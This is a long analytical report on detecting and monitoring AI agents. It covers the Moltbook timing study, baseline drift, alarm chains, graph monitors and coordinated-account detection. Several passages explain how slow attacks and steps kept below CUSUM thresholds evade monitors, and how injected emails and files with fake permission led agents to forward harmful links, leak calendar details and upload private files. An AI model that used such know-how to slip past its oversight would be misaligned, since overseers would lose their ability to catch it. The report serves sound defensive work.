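In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used a timing measure to find out which Moltbook agents were running by themselves and which had a person prompting them. The study dates from February 2026, when the forum was two weeks old and its agents' apparent claims to be conscious had made headlines.

The method relies on the agents' wake-up cycle. OpenClaw, the open-source software behind Moltbook's agents, has a scheduler called the heartbeat that wakes an agent at set intervals. The agent reads the forum, decides whether to post, then goes dormant until the next cycle. According to Li, Moltbook's instructions set the interval at four hours or more. Li reasoned that an agent left to its schedule would post at regular intervals, whereas a person might prompt it at any moment.

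Li measured regularity by the *coefficient of variation*, the standard deviation of the intervals between an author's posts divided by their mean. It is 0 for perfectly regular posting. Li classed authors below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1.0 as human-influenced, and the rest as ambiguous. The data covered 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments by 55,932 agents over fourteen days, but only 9,838 authors had the five posts needed to be classified. Of these, 15.3% were classed as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as ambiguous.

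Li also traced six viral themes to their first appearance. None began with a clearly autonomous account. Three, including the consciousness claims and a religion about crustaceans, began with accounts that posted irregularly. Li attributed a fourth theme, hostility to humans, to people, mainly because its share of posts fell sevenfold after a platform shutdown.

That shutdown undermines the classification. Take an agent that posts exactly every four hours and has twelve such intervals plus one gap of 44 hours, the length Li gives for the shutdown. The mean interval is 92 / 13, or 7.1 hours, the standard deviation is about 10.7 hours, and the coefficient of variation is about 1.5. Li's rule would classify this agent as human-influenced, even though it kept to its schedule apart from the shutdown. A longer record doesn't solve the problem. Fourteen days less 44 hours leave room for 73 four-hour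 intervals, and the coefficient would still be 1.02. Any agent that posted regularly every four hours, before and after the shutdown, would therefore be classified as human-influenced unless the gap was removed. Li describes filtering out intervals shorter than one second but doesn't mention removing the shutdown gap.

Eziz (2026), in *Fast Response or Silence*, avoided this problem. The comments from Moltbook's first week had a 41.7-hour gap, so Eziz tested for rhythm only in the longest unbroken stretch and found at most a weak four-hour rhythm across the platform. That does not refute Li, because agents can each keep a regular schedule without being synchronised with one another.

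Li's shorter windows suggest that the gap mattered. In the three-day windows after the restart, the autonomous share was 47.9% and then 39.3%, compared with 15.3% over the whole fortnight. Li interprets the jump as scheduled agents resuming before people did, but those windows also contain no shutdown, so the share would have risen even if behaviour had not changed. Short windows also make agents look more regular. Li found that extending the study from ten days to fourteen lowered the autonomous share by 4.7 percentage points. None of these percentages is a reliable estimate of how many agents ran by themselves.

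Other interruptions have the same effect. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that Moltbook shortened the wake-up interval from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February, during Li's study period. An agent that followed both instructions exactly, for twelve intervals each, would have a coefficient of 0.78 and count as ambiguous. Technical faults also disrupt schedules. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers ran their own Moltbook agents every 20 minutes and restarted failed sessions by hand, sometimes at a different frequency.

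### Checking Li's validation

Li had no posts known to come from people or from unprompted agents, so the shutdown was also the main validation. The restart reset every agent's login credentials, and operators had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the authors who posted in the first six hours, 87.7% were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that human-influenced agents returned first.

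This check is partly circular because an author who posted both before the shutdown and just after it has the gap in its record, which raises its coefficient regardless of who was in control. The 36.9% also does not match the 54.8% that Li reports for the full sample. The paper contradicts itself about which agents returned first. In one passage human-operated agents come back first, while in another the scheduled agents resume "before human operators re-engaged".

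The dates are uncertain too. Li puts the start at 17:35 UTC on 31 January and the restart at 13:25 UTC on 3 February, which are about 68 hours apart. A restart on 2 February would fit the stated 44 hours. In the archive Eziz used, comments resume early on 2 February and posts continue through the gap in comments, so Eziz suspects a fault in the archive rather than a halt of the whole platform. *MoltNet* (2026) lists four datasets that cover 2 February, and Li's own data include comments from that day.

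The content of the posts did not support the timing classes either. Li scored posts for promotional language, signs of a completed task and forced talk about being an AI, then compared the scores with those classes. The association was 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 and was not statistically significant. Li treats timing and content as separate dimensions of human influence, which is possible, since a person can schedule advertisements. But the result would look the same if either or both measures failed to detect human influence at all.

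Zerhoudi and colleagues interpret irregular timing in the opposite way, as a sign of automation. They found it in 99 of the 100 most active lasting agents, which acted in bursts, with less than a second between actions, and paused for long periods between bursts. They combined posts with comments, while Li used posts alone, so the figures are not directly comparable. Even so, irregular timing cannot by itself show whether a person is in control.

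Li may still be right that people were behind much of the viral material. Security researchers had found Moltbook's database open, and about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents. Journalists also reported that anyone could post as any agent. Li warns that errors may remain because the work took under three weeks and relied heavily on AI tools. The classification needs to be rerun with the shutdown excluded and a separate baseline for each wake-up interval.

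### The four accounts behind 32% of comments

Li's evidence of a bot farm is much stronger and doesn't depend on the coefficient of variation. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, or 32.4% of those Li had collected up to 5 February. At least two of them commented on each of 877 posts, a median of 12 seconds apart. Li infers that one operator ran all four with a script. Their comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts, so a search for repeated wording would probably have missed them.

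A simple baseline for comment volume would have flagged the four accounts, which together posted 35 comments on 3 February and 118,199 on 5 February. Their share of comments then fell to 0.5%, which Li links to action by the platform, and other high-volume accounts appeared with different timing patterns. A rule based only on 12-second gaps would have missed these other accounts.

The accounts' share of everything posted may have been far smaller than 32%. Li collected complete comment threads for only part of the platform, and Zerhoudi and colleagues report a peak of 2.2 million comments in a single day between 4 and 6 February.

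### Fixed and moving baselines

A baseline that keeps updating can miss drift, while a fixed one can raise false alarms when an agent changes for good reasons. Such legitimate changes were large on Moltbook. On 25 February the platform added a puzzle for new posts and relaxed the rules on following others, and daily posts rose by 160% in the following week. Around 1 March it told agents not to post just because time had passed, and daily posts fell by 48%. These are before-and-after comparisons, so other events may have contributed. Comparing each agent with its peers helps to explain such shifts. If they all change on the same day, the first thing to check is whether the platform changed.

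Helm and colleagues compared a fixed baseline with a moving one in a simulation. Five agents, each with its own memory, questioned one another about 50 facts, ten of which changed over time, so honest agents had to keep learning. The baseline fixed on steps 100 to 300 repeatedly raised false alarms. The moving baseline, which always used the latest 200 steps, avoided most of them.

The researchers then made one agent turn hostile at step 400. It began giving a set phrase instead of an answer, and the probability of this rose to 75%. When the rise took 10 steps, the monitor with the moving baseline clearly detected it. When it took 800, the alarm limits drifted along with the agent's behaviour and the monitor mostly raised no alarm. The slow attack also did more lasting damage. The honest agents' accuracy settled at a lower level after it, but partly recovered after the fast attack. Helm and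 colleagues repeated the slow and fast attacks 100 times each, using a simple program instead of the language model to save money. At the least sensitive setting, the slow attack was almost indistinguishable from no attack.

They also show mathematically why a moving baseline eventually stops detecting a lasting change. Once its window contains only data from after the change, the chance of an alarm returns to the ordinary false alarm rate. With a 28-day window, the letting agency would have 28 days to notice that its assistant now asks for more personal details. CUSUM doesn't solve this problem. With a moving baseline, it can still add up the excess while the change enters the window, but an attacker can prevent the sum from growing by keeping each step below k. With a fixed baseline, it also adds up legitimate changes.

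Suppose the assistant's requests grow by 2% a week, so the mean rises from 2 to 5.6 a day over a year. During that year, the mean is never more than about 8% higher than it was four weeks earlier. That is a difference of less than half a request a day, well below the allowance of 1.

Helm and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that no monitor can both allow all legitimate learning and detect every slow attacker. Their results for moving baselines assume that normal behaviour is statistically stable, an assumption that failed in their own simulation. They suggest running a daily check and CUSUM side by side, since an attack paced to evade one may not evade the other.

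The agency can also keep two baselines, a moving one for the daily alarms and a frozen copy of the original. Every three months, someone would compare the assistant with the frozen copy and look for the cause of any large difference. In the example, the mean would be about 3.3 after six months, and four weeks of data would usually be enough to tell that from 2. The agency should replace the frozen copy only when the log records a good reason, such as an approved change to the instructions. It should also read a sample of conversations from the reference period, because if the agent was already misbehaving then, the misbehaviour would be part of the baseline.

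### Behaviour that waits for a trigger

A baseline cannot reveal behaviour that has not yet occurred. Until step 400, the hostile agent in the simulation took part like the others, so its record looked normal. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a document that an agent retrieves during a routine web search can corrupt the agent's long-term memory and influence an unrelated conversation weeks later, with no detectable anomaly at either point. The model itself can also contain hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular phrase or situation.

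For the letting assistant, the trigger might be an applicant who mentions an inheritance. If only one applicant in a thousand does so, the assistant could ask that person for bank details without visibly changing its daily average. A rule that checks every request for bank details would have a better chance of catching this one. If the log also records what the assistant writes to its memory, an investigator can look for the document that contained the planted instruction.

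## Setting alarms in real time

If the letting assistant asks an applicant for bank details, a check before the message goes out can prevent the harm, but an alarm based on the day's total comes too late. A live check has to cover every message, though, and careful checks take a lot of time or compute. The usual solution is to check in stages, starting with fixed rules, then a lightweight classifier, then a language model that judges whatever the classifier flagged, and finally a human reviewer. Alarms from CUSUM and other baseline methods can go straight to the later stages.

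### The alarm chain

*Fixed rules* handle the clear cases. The letting agency could block every message with a payment link that isn't on its own list, and let through a standard reply about opening hours. Rules cost almost nothing and act at once, but they cover only what somebody foresaw. Srikumar, who leads the AI safety programme at the non-profit Partnership on AI, argues that monitoring exists for the failures nobody can predict. People also write rules too loosely. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 almost half the active users of the command-line version of Claude Code, the company's tool for writing and running programs, had written rules that let some commands skip approval. Many of those rules would allow practically any command.

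*A lightweight classifier* scores everything the rules don't settle. *Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes TikTok's version for videos. Its first stage compares each new video with a bank of known high-risk ones and drops any that resemble none of them. This removed 97.5% of the traffic before it reached the large model. The researchers report that the system uses 1.5% of the computation the large model would need to check everything. In live trials on 12 kinds of violation, automatic actions rose by 41% and precision improved by 19%. But the researchers measured the large model's accuracy on videos that the first stage had passed on, so those scores don't show how many violations the first stage dropped. They acknowledge that it can miss some. A filter like this is weakest against a new kind of harm, because the bank contains nothing similar.

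*A language model judge* reads what remains, with more context and time to reason. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for a chain of checks that decides whether the agent may act without asking its user. After the rules, a model serves as a fast filter and decides whether to block the action. If it would, the same model reasons step by step and decides again. On 10,000 real actions from the company's employees, the filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together 0.4%.

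The second stage also let more harm through, raising the share missed from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. The letting agency's judge could make the same mistake if the landlord had written "get the paperwork done" and the assistant then asked for bank details.

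*A human reviewer* can ask questions and use knowledge that no log contains, but is slow and gets tired. Anthropic commissioned a study of 1,053 paid testers, who each approved or refused a coding agent's commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, and their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic sells that check, and the testers were not working on their own projects, where they would have had more to lose. A dedicated reviewer who receives only flagged cases may also do better.

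In the table below, the costs and delays are rough, and the last column gives measurements.

| Stage | Cost | Delay | Typical error | Measured example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Almost none | None that a user would notice | Missing what nobody listed | Almost half of Claude Code's command-line users had rules that skip approval |
| Cheap classifier | Low per item, but paid on nearly everything | Usually under a second | Many false alarms | 8.5% of harmless actions blocked, 6.6% of harmful ones missed |
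| Language model judge | Higher per item, paid on few items | Usually seconds | Mistaking a vague remark for permission | 0.4% and 17%, for both stages together |
| Human reviewer | Highest | Minutes to days | Approving out of habit | 13.6% of dangerous commands stopped |

Each stage can miss harmful messages, which then never reach the next stage. If three stages each catch 90% of the harmful messages that reach them, together they catch 73%. The early stages should therefore flag too much rather than too little, and Anthropic instructs its fast filter to err on the side of blocking.

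The judge's errors also depend on what it reads. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the judge, because an agent could persuade it to approve a bad action. A social agent's messages are its actions, so the judge has to read them, but it doesn't need the agent's reasons for sending them.

### When to hold an action back

Monitoring can stop an action before it happens or examine it afterwards. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* gives three criteria for deciding how much live checking an agent needs.

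- *Stakes* are the consequences of a failure. They are high if the agent handles sensitive personal data, works where somebody's health or safety is at risk, or can create legal liability by what it tells people. Scheduling and summarising are low-stakes tasks.
- *Reversibility* is how easily someone can undo the action. Payments, deletions and sent messages count as irreversible, while actions in a test environment are reversible.
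- *Affordances* are what the agent's design enables it to do. An agent that chooses its own tools, plans at length and keeps its memory between sessions can fail in less obvious ways than one with a fixed procedure.

Sent messages count as irreversible, so almost everything a social agent does would fall into that class, and a company that held back every message would no longer have a working agent. A more practical test for conversation is whether a second message could still correct the mistake. The agency can correct a wrong viewing time, but it can't retrieve a bank number that someone has already copied.

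| The letting assistant's action | Stakes | Can a correction help? | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers a viewing time | Low | Yes | Later, on a sample |
| Claims that another couple is about to sign | High, since a false claim may create liability | Only until the applicant signs | Before sending, against the booking records |
| Asks for bank details | High | No, once the applicant has answered | Held until a person approves |
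| Saves a note about an applicant to its memory | Depends on the note | Yes, if the log shows where the note went | When it saves the note, and again in a regular review |

The table leaves most ordinary conversation to later review. Some harms also need later review, even when the stakes are high. The shopping assistant's well-timed reminders, for example, would pass any check that looked at one message at a time. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) accordingly treats auditing after the fact and real-time monitoring as separate oversight practices.

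Partnership on AI warns that live monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents, and that badly adjusted alarms can overwhelm the people who receive them. Its framework is mainly about agents that fail their users, but the forty car-park accounts did what their operator wanted. A platform that applied the framework's criteria to them would have to consider the stakes for the town as well as for the operator.

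A conversation can continue after an action is blocked. In Claude Code, the agent is told why the action was blocked and looks for a safer way to do the task, so a false alarm usually leads to only one retry. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user. That limit matters more for social agents, because they could reword a manipulative message until one version passed.

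### One million accounts

Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts and 1% of them, or 10,000, are hidden agents. Its detector has 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate.

- It flags 90% of the 10,000 hidden agents, which is 9,000.
- It flags 5% of the 990,000 ordinary accounts, which is 49,500.
- Precision is 9,000 / (9,000 + 49,500), or about 15%.

Five of every six flagged accounts would belong to innocent people. At five minutes each, reviewing all 58,500 flags would take 4,875 hours. A team of ten working seven-hour days would finish in about 14 weeks.

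To work out what false positive rate the platform needs, write p for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false positive rate. Then

precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p)).

For 90% precision, the 9,000 true flags can come with only 1,000 false ones. So f must be at most 1,000 / 990,000, or about 0.1%, a fiftieth of the original rate.

| False positive rate | False flags | Precision, with 9,000 true flags |
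|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,500 | 15% |
| 1% | 9,900 | 48% |
| 0.4% | 3,960 | 69% |
| 0.1% | 990 | 90% |

Even at the 0.4% false positive rate that Anthropic measured for coding actions, almost a third of these flags would be false. Detecting hidden agents on a social network is a different problem, and the Claude Code figures are not evidence that a detector would do as well there. Raising a single detector's threshold to lower its false positive rate also lowers its recall, so in practice it would catch fewer than 9,000 agents.

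### Why independence matters in a second check

A second check can remove many of the false flags. Suppose it also has 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate, and the platform acts only when both checks flag an account. If their errors are independent, the second check confirms 8,100 of the 9,000 hidden agents and 2,475 of the 49,500 innocent accounts. Precision rises from 15% to 77%, and recall falls from 90% to 81%.

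Independence here means that the second check is no more likely to flag innocent people whom the first check flagged than other innocent people. Checks often aren't independent. If both score writing style, for example, both may flag people who write carefully in a second language. Suppose the second check repeats half of the first one's false flags, so 24,750 innocent accounts remain flagged. Even if it confirmed all 9,000 hidden agents, precision would be only 27%. A check on something else, such as login records, would make its own errors but would be less likely to repeat the first check's errors.

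Anthropic's two groups of figures show both outcomes. The judge cleared about 95% of the fast filter's false alarms, which is as good as the independent check in the example. It did this even though it uses the same model as the filter and almost the same text. Careful reasoning evidently corrected what a quick answer got wrong, but it could not supply missing information. Neither stage receives the agent's search results, so neither can tell whether the agent found a job number in a database or made it up. A judge with the same limits could not tell from the letting assistant's messages that the other couple doesn't exist.

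The study of 1,053 testers compares two different kinds of check, a person and a program. The testers stopped 15% of the dangerous commands that the program blocked, but only six (5%) of the 116 that it allowed. If the testers' errors had been independent of the program's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116. The dangerous commands that the program missed apparently looked harmless to people too. Adding the testers' refusals to the program's would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

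### Choosing the threshold

Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to set the threshold for an alarm. The choice depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Suppose the platform with a million accounts can choose between two settings.

| Setting | Recall | False positive rate | Hidden agents missed | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 90% | 5% | 1,000 | 49,500 |
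| Strict | 70% | 0.5% | 3,000 | 4,950 |

The sensitive setting finds 2,000 more hidden agents and raises 44,550 more false alarms, or about 22 for each extra agent. It is the better choice only if missing an agent does more than 22 times as much harm as flagging an innocent account.

The same reasoning works for a single message. If M is the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm, an alarm is worthwhile when the probability of harm is above

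F / (F + M).

For the letting agency, a fraudulent request might cost an applicant £2,000, and a reviewer's time might cost £5. The agency should send a message for review when the probability of fraud is above 0.25%. If the alarm instead shut down the assistant, at a cost of £200, the threshold would be about 9%. One score can therefore have several thresholds, such as a low one for a quick review and a higher one for drastic action.

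The formula needs real probabilities. Wang and colleagues turn their model's yes-or-no answer into a number between 0 and 1 so that they can adjust the threshold, but that number may not be a probability. To check, the agency can collect messages that scored about 0.1 and see whether roughly one in ten was harmful.

It also assumes that reviewers are equally good however many alarms they receive, but the falling catch rate in the Claude Code study suggests otherwise. Suppose reviewers receive 58,500 flags at the sensitive setting, including 9,000 hidden agents, and are so tired that they recognise only 60% of those agents, or 5,400. If they receive 11,950 flags at the strict setting, including 7,000 hidden agents, and recognise 90% of them, they find 6,300, so the strict setting would stop more hidden agents even though it flags fewer.

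A manager can check for this by planting known cases in the queue, much as the researchers planted dangerous commands. If reviewers stop recognising them after two hours, the manager can shorten shifts, hire more people or raise the threshold. Sorting the queue by probable harm rather than arrival time also helps, because the cases the team doesn't reach will then be the least urgent.

### Monitoring several agents as a graph

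Some companies divide a task among several agents, and a harmful result can come from a sequence of messages that each look reasonable. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) represents such a system as a graph. Its nodes (points) are agents and tools, and its edges (the lines between them) are messages and uses of tools. Each edge records the time and content of the exchange. The monitor, also called SentinelAgent, is itself built on a language model and makes three kinds of check.

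- *Node checks* examine whether an agent or tool keeps to its role. An agent that uses a tool outside its permissions would fail.
- *Edge checks* examine what passes between two nodes, for instance whether a message contains planted instructions.
- *Path checks* compare a whole sequence of steps with known routes of attack, since every step may be acceptable on its own.

Before the agents start work, a language model reads the system's design and drafts a list of normal and risky paths, which security experts then correct. Treating every unexpected path as an attack would cause too many false alarms. While the agents work, software builds the graph from their activity records in near real time. If a path looks suspicious, SentinelAgent repeats the node and edge checks at a more sensitive setting. If the repeated checks find nothing, it passes the case to a person.

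He et al. tried this on two systems. One was an email assistant in which one agent sorts incoming mail, another summarises it and a third replies. In the first attack, an email disguised as a personnel notice contained a request to forward a harmful link, and the assistant forwarded it from the user's account. In the second, a stranger emailed to ask what the user was doing just then. The assistant checked the user's calendar and replied that he was busy with his wife's dinner.

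The other system was Magentic-One, Microsoft's general-purpose group of agents. An attacker hid instructions in a text file, along with a fake exchange in which the user appeared to give permission, and the agents uploaded a private file to an outside server.

He and colleagues report that SentinelAgent detected the attacks, but they tested it on only a handful, which they made themselves. They give no detection rate, false positive rate or measured delay, and they don't compare the graph with a simpler monitor. The two email attacks are also a poor test of the path checks. According to the paper, both followed the same paths as legitimate mail, so the node and edge checks had to distinguish the attacks from it. Yet the paper also lists a departure from the normal path among the signs of attack.

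The researchers acknowledge that the method depends on good rules, that the monitoring model can itself make mistakes or be deceived, and that large graphs may take substantial resources to maintain. The method also requires access to all traffic between the agents, which an operator can record but a platform usually cannot see.

### What alert counts show

The business software company Salesforce runs one of the few large monitoring systems with published alert figures. In *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, a talk at a conference for AI security practitioners, Rittinghouse and Huang (2026) described how the company narrows the roughly 1.8 million prompts its customers' agents receive each day to fewer than 30 alerts. According to a summary of the talk's transcript, also titled *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts* (2026), the system covers 55,000 customer organisations and over 12,000 agents active each day.

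Salesforce does not read the prompts, because they are customers' data. It compares each session with separate baselines for the user, the agent and the organisation, looking at how many database calls the agent made, how much data it took and how rarely agents use the fields it accessed. Agents vary less than people do, so adding a baseline for each agent produced fewer false alarms than using baselines for users alone. The team dropped a measure of query complexity because the agents write the database queries, so the measure mostly reflected the agent's design. The team had originally expected complicated queries to be a sign of an attacker.

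The system scores sessions in batches, 12 to 24 hours afterward. Investigators can use these scores to find a compromised agent, but the delay is too long to stop a fraudulent message. The company plans to score sessions as they happen and automatically shut down the most extreme ones. New agents cause many false alarms for about their first 14 days. The speakers advised warning reviewers about this, because reviewers otherwise lose trust in the system.

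A small team can handle 30 alerts a day, but the system could still be missing many abusive prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 were abusive, there would be 180 a day. Even if every alert correctly flagged a different one, the system would catch only about 17% of them. At the time of the talk, the team was still working on a way to record which alerts were correct, so precision was uncertain too. A monitor that never reads the conversation can detect an agent copying a customer database, but not one inventing a rival couple.

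OpenAI's figures for its internal coding agents have the same limitation. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the company monitored tens of millions of sessions in five months. About 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests by its own staff, and none of the real conversations reached the highest level. OpenAI also says that the monitor flagged every case employees had reported separately. That is some evidence of recall, but only for misbehaviour that a person had noticed. If an agent hid its actions well, they would appear in neither the alerts nor the employees' reports.

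Reviewers can estimate misses only by examining cases that raised no alarm, and they need a large sample when harm is rare. If they read 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged prompts and found none harmful, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 was harmful. At Salesforce's volume, that would still allow up to 1,800 harmful prompts a day.

Staged attacks can test an alarm with fewer cases. Salesforce plans to have a team attack its agents in a controlled setting before it allows automatic shutdowns. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to attack the check in Claude Code. Anthropic then strengthened the check against the attacks that succeeded, and Apollo tested it again with attacks Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets of attacks, the share that the check missed fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed the attacks to be hard to catch, so these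 rates do not show how often the check misses attacks in ordinary use.

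## Finding undisclosed agents and coordinated accounts

When an agent's account passes for a person's, the platform has no log of the agent's instructions and may not suspect that it is an agent, so it has to rely on the account's behavior. It can look for single accounts that behave unlike people, or groups of accounts that behave more alike than independent people would.

### Single accounts that change too little or too much

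*Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an account's behaviour varies over time. The method first encodes the account's history as a string of symbols, in which T stands for an original post, r for a repost, p for a reply and a dot for a long pause. If the invented nurse in the car-park campaign replies to a neighbour, posts a complaint an hour later and reposts the baker's complaint that evening, her string is p.T.r. A second string records what her posts contained, such as text, links, hashtags or pictures.

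Software then cuts each string into segments, for instance at every pause longer than an hour or after every four symbols. It compares each segment with the one before it, or with everything before it. The researchers tried two measures of the difference. *Cosine distance* counts the symbols in each segment, treats the two sets of counts as vectors u and v, and calculates

1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

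The result is 0 if the segments contain the same symbols in the same proportions, and 1 if they have none in common. It ignores the order of the symbols, which *compression distance* takes into account. If C(s) is the length of a segment in bytes after a program such as zlib has compressed it, and s₁s₂ is the two segments joined together, this distance is

(C(s₁s₂) − min(C(s₁), C(s₂))) / max(C(s₁), C(s₂)).

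Segments that repeat the same pattern compress well together. If two segments compress to 40 and 50 bytes separately and 55 bytes together, the distance between them is (55 − 40) / 50, or 0.3. If they compress to 85 bytes together, the distance is 0.9.

For each account, the researchers sorted the distances into ten ranges for actions and ten for content, which gave them 20 numbers. A classifier then labelled the account based on the known accounts with the most similar numbers. Human accounts mostly changed a moderate amount, with cosine distances that peaked between 0.1 and 0.3. Some bots barely changed, while others changed drastically, possibly because their owners had put them to a new use.

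The results below are F1 scores, which combine precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). The score is low if either is low.

| Test | Behaviour change | Other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Bots in public Twitter datasets | 0.86 | Botometer 0.92 |
| The fox8 botnet | 0.94 | Shared reposts 0.99, posting times 0.99, hashtags 0.34 |
| 32 influence campaigns (average) | 0.88 | Posting times 0.76, hashtags 0.56, shared reposts 0.53 |

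Botometer, a bot detector from Indiana University, uses more than 1,000 features of an account, so 0.86 from 20 numbers is a good result. But all the data come from before Twitter became X. Bots also made up 43% of the accounts in the first test and half in the fox8 test. In the third, half of the accounts belonged to influence campaigns, some of which employ people rather than bots. Bots and campaign accounts are probably much rarer on a real platform, which would lower precision and therefore F1.

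The 0.88 score measures how well the method finds one more member of a known campaign, which is easier than finding a new campaign. To classify each account, the researchers trained the classifier on all the other accounts in that campaign's dataset, with their labels. They also tried several settings and reported the best result, which tends to overstate a method's performance.

### What fox8 showed about bot detectors

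Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, found the fox8 botnet because its careless operator let some bots post ChatGPT's refusals. They searched Twitter for "as an ai language model", a phrase ChatGPT used when it refused a request, and found 9,112 accounts. In a sample of 100, 76 were probably people sharing ChatGPT's output. Several of the rest linked to the same three dubious websites, including fox8.news, and these links led the researchers to 1,140 accounts.

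The accounts used stolen selfies, promoted cryptocurrency, and followed and replied to one another. Botometer detected almost none of them. Its makers trained it before ChatGPT appeared, and each account looked human on its own. A good score on older bots is therefore weak evidence that a detector will catch agents that run on language models. Wang and Lin (2026) likewise argue in *TRACE-Bot* that such agents can vary their language and habits in ways that the designers of conventional detectors assumed bots could not.

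Yang and Menczer also tried to identify AI-generated text by running each account's posts through a detector that OpenAI offered at the time and averaging the scores. With the best threshold, this method reached an F1 of 0.84 on the fox8 accounts and an equal number of human ones. The same threshold flagged 815 of 1,986 randomly chosen Twitter accounts, or 41%. The researchers examined the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many of the errors came from short posts, such as "thank you" and "amen", which both scored above the threshold.

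The scores of 0.99 on fox8 may also be too high. The human accounts in that test came from older datasets, and their posts were written years before the bots' posts. A person whose posts end in 2018 could not have reposted the same message as a bot in 2023, or posted in the same hour. The methods that compare reposts and posting times may therefore have separated the two groups partly by date.

### Linking accounts through what they share

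Fox8's members were identifiable by their connections. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) describes a general way to find such groups without labelled examples.

1. *Choose a trace.* This is something that independent people would seldom have in common, such as a set of links, a sequence of hashtags or a pattern of posting times. The four Moltbook accounts that commented seconds apart left a trace of this kind.
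2. *Link accounts to traces.* The result is a network with accounts on one side and, for example, reposted messages on the other.
3. *Give rare traces more weight.* A common weight is ln(1 + N/n), where N is the number of accounts and n the number that share the item. Among 1,000 accounts, an item that 500 share has a weight of 1.1, and one that five share has a weight of 5.3.
4. *Link similar accounts.* Software compares the weighted traces of every pair and keeps only the strongest links.
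5. *Find groups and review them.* People then read what the accounts in each group posted.

Pacheco and colleagues expected operators to use language models to reword their messages but keep the campaign's hashtags. They therefore looked for accounts that used the same hashtags in the same order on the same day, and found 1,809 around the 2018 US midterm elections.

These groups need not consist of AI agents. In two of the three cases where the researchers could check, most of the coordinated accounts had human-like bot scores. The method detects accounts that are unlikely to be independent, so it can find the forty car-park accounts whether a program or a group of people runs them.

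The choice of which links between accounts to keep is a weak point. In several case studies, Pacheco and colleagues kept the strongest 0.5% or 1%. This rule always leaves some links, even when nobody is coordinating, so analysts have to compare the similarity of two accounts with what chance would produce.

### How much overlap chance produces

Suppose two accounts each share 20 of 10,000 posts, and all the posts are equally popular. On average they will have 20 × 20 / 10,000, or 0.04, posts in common. The probability that they have exactly x in common is

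(20 choose x) × (9,980 choose 20 − x) / (10,000 choose 20),

where "n choose k" is the number of ways to pick k things from n. Adding this up for five or more gives about 3 in 10 billion, which looks like proof of a common plan. But 100,000 accounts form about 5 billion pairs, so one or two pairs would reach five by luck. A common shortcut, the Poisson approximation, gives about 8 in 10 billion and four lucky pairs.

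Unequal popularity makes far more difference. If 100 of the posts attract half of everyone's shares, each account shares 10 of those and 10 of the other 9,900. The expected overlap then rises from 0.04 to about 1, and the chance of two accounts having five or more posts in common rises to about 7.5 in 10,000. Among 100,000 uncoordinated accounts, about 3.7 million pairs would overlap that much by chance. A monitor that relied on the formula above would flag all of them. *How null-model constraints affect statistical validation in projected bipartite networks* (2026) makes the general point that this formula, the hypergeometric distribution, ignores differences in popularity.

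Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, allow for popularity and for how active each account is. Their idea is to list every act of sharing as an account and an item, keep the accounts in place and shuffle the items. Every account stays as active as before and every item as popular, but any plan that connected them disappears. The researchers approximate this with 100,000 random draws for each combination of activity levels. If β of the draws are at least as similar as the real pair, the pair's p-value is

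(1 + β) / (1 + 100,000).

A small p-value means that chance rarely produces so much similarity. In data on a Cuban campaign, two pairs of accounts each had a similarity of about 0.74. The p-value was below 0.01 for the less active pair but above 0.9 for the busier pair, because very active accounts share many popular hashtags even without coordinating.

Silva and colleagues then multiplied the p-values for reposts, hashtags and links, so that several weak signs could add up, and multiplied again across each account's partners. They tested variants of this method on nine campaigns and measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen campaign account ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing scores 0.5. The best variant averaged about 0.75, but ranged from 1.0 on a Venezuelan campaign to 0.34 on an Iranian one. Only about half of the campaign accounts, 4,937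 of 9,822, were active enough to score, so accounts that each post a handful of complaints about parking could escape the test.

The result also depends on what counts as chance. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, compared four definitions of chance across 26 campaigns. One allows for the hours when each person is usually online, and another for the rush of attention when an item goes viral. Changing the definition changed the conclusion about detectability for most kinds of action. The researchers could also find an unusually dense group in nearly every kind of data, whether or not the group matched the campaign, so a dense cluster on a network diagram is weak evidence of coordination.

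Iannucci and colleagues also work out when no method can succeed. They define a group's signal as the average of −ln(p) − 1 over its pairs, which is zero for unrelated accounts. For a small group of k accounts among n, no test is reliable if the signal is below about

√(2 ln(n/k) / (k − 1)).

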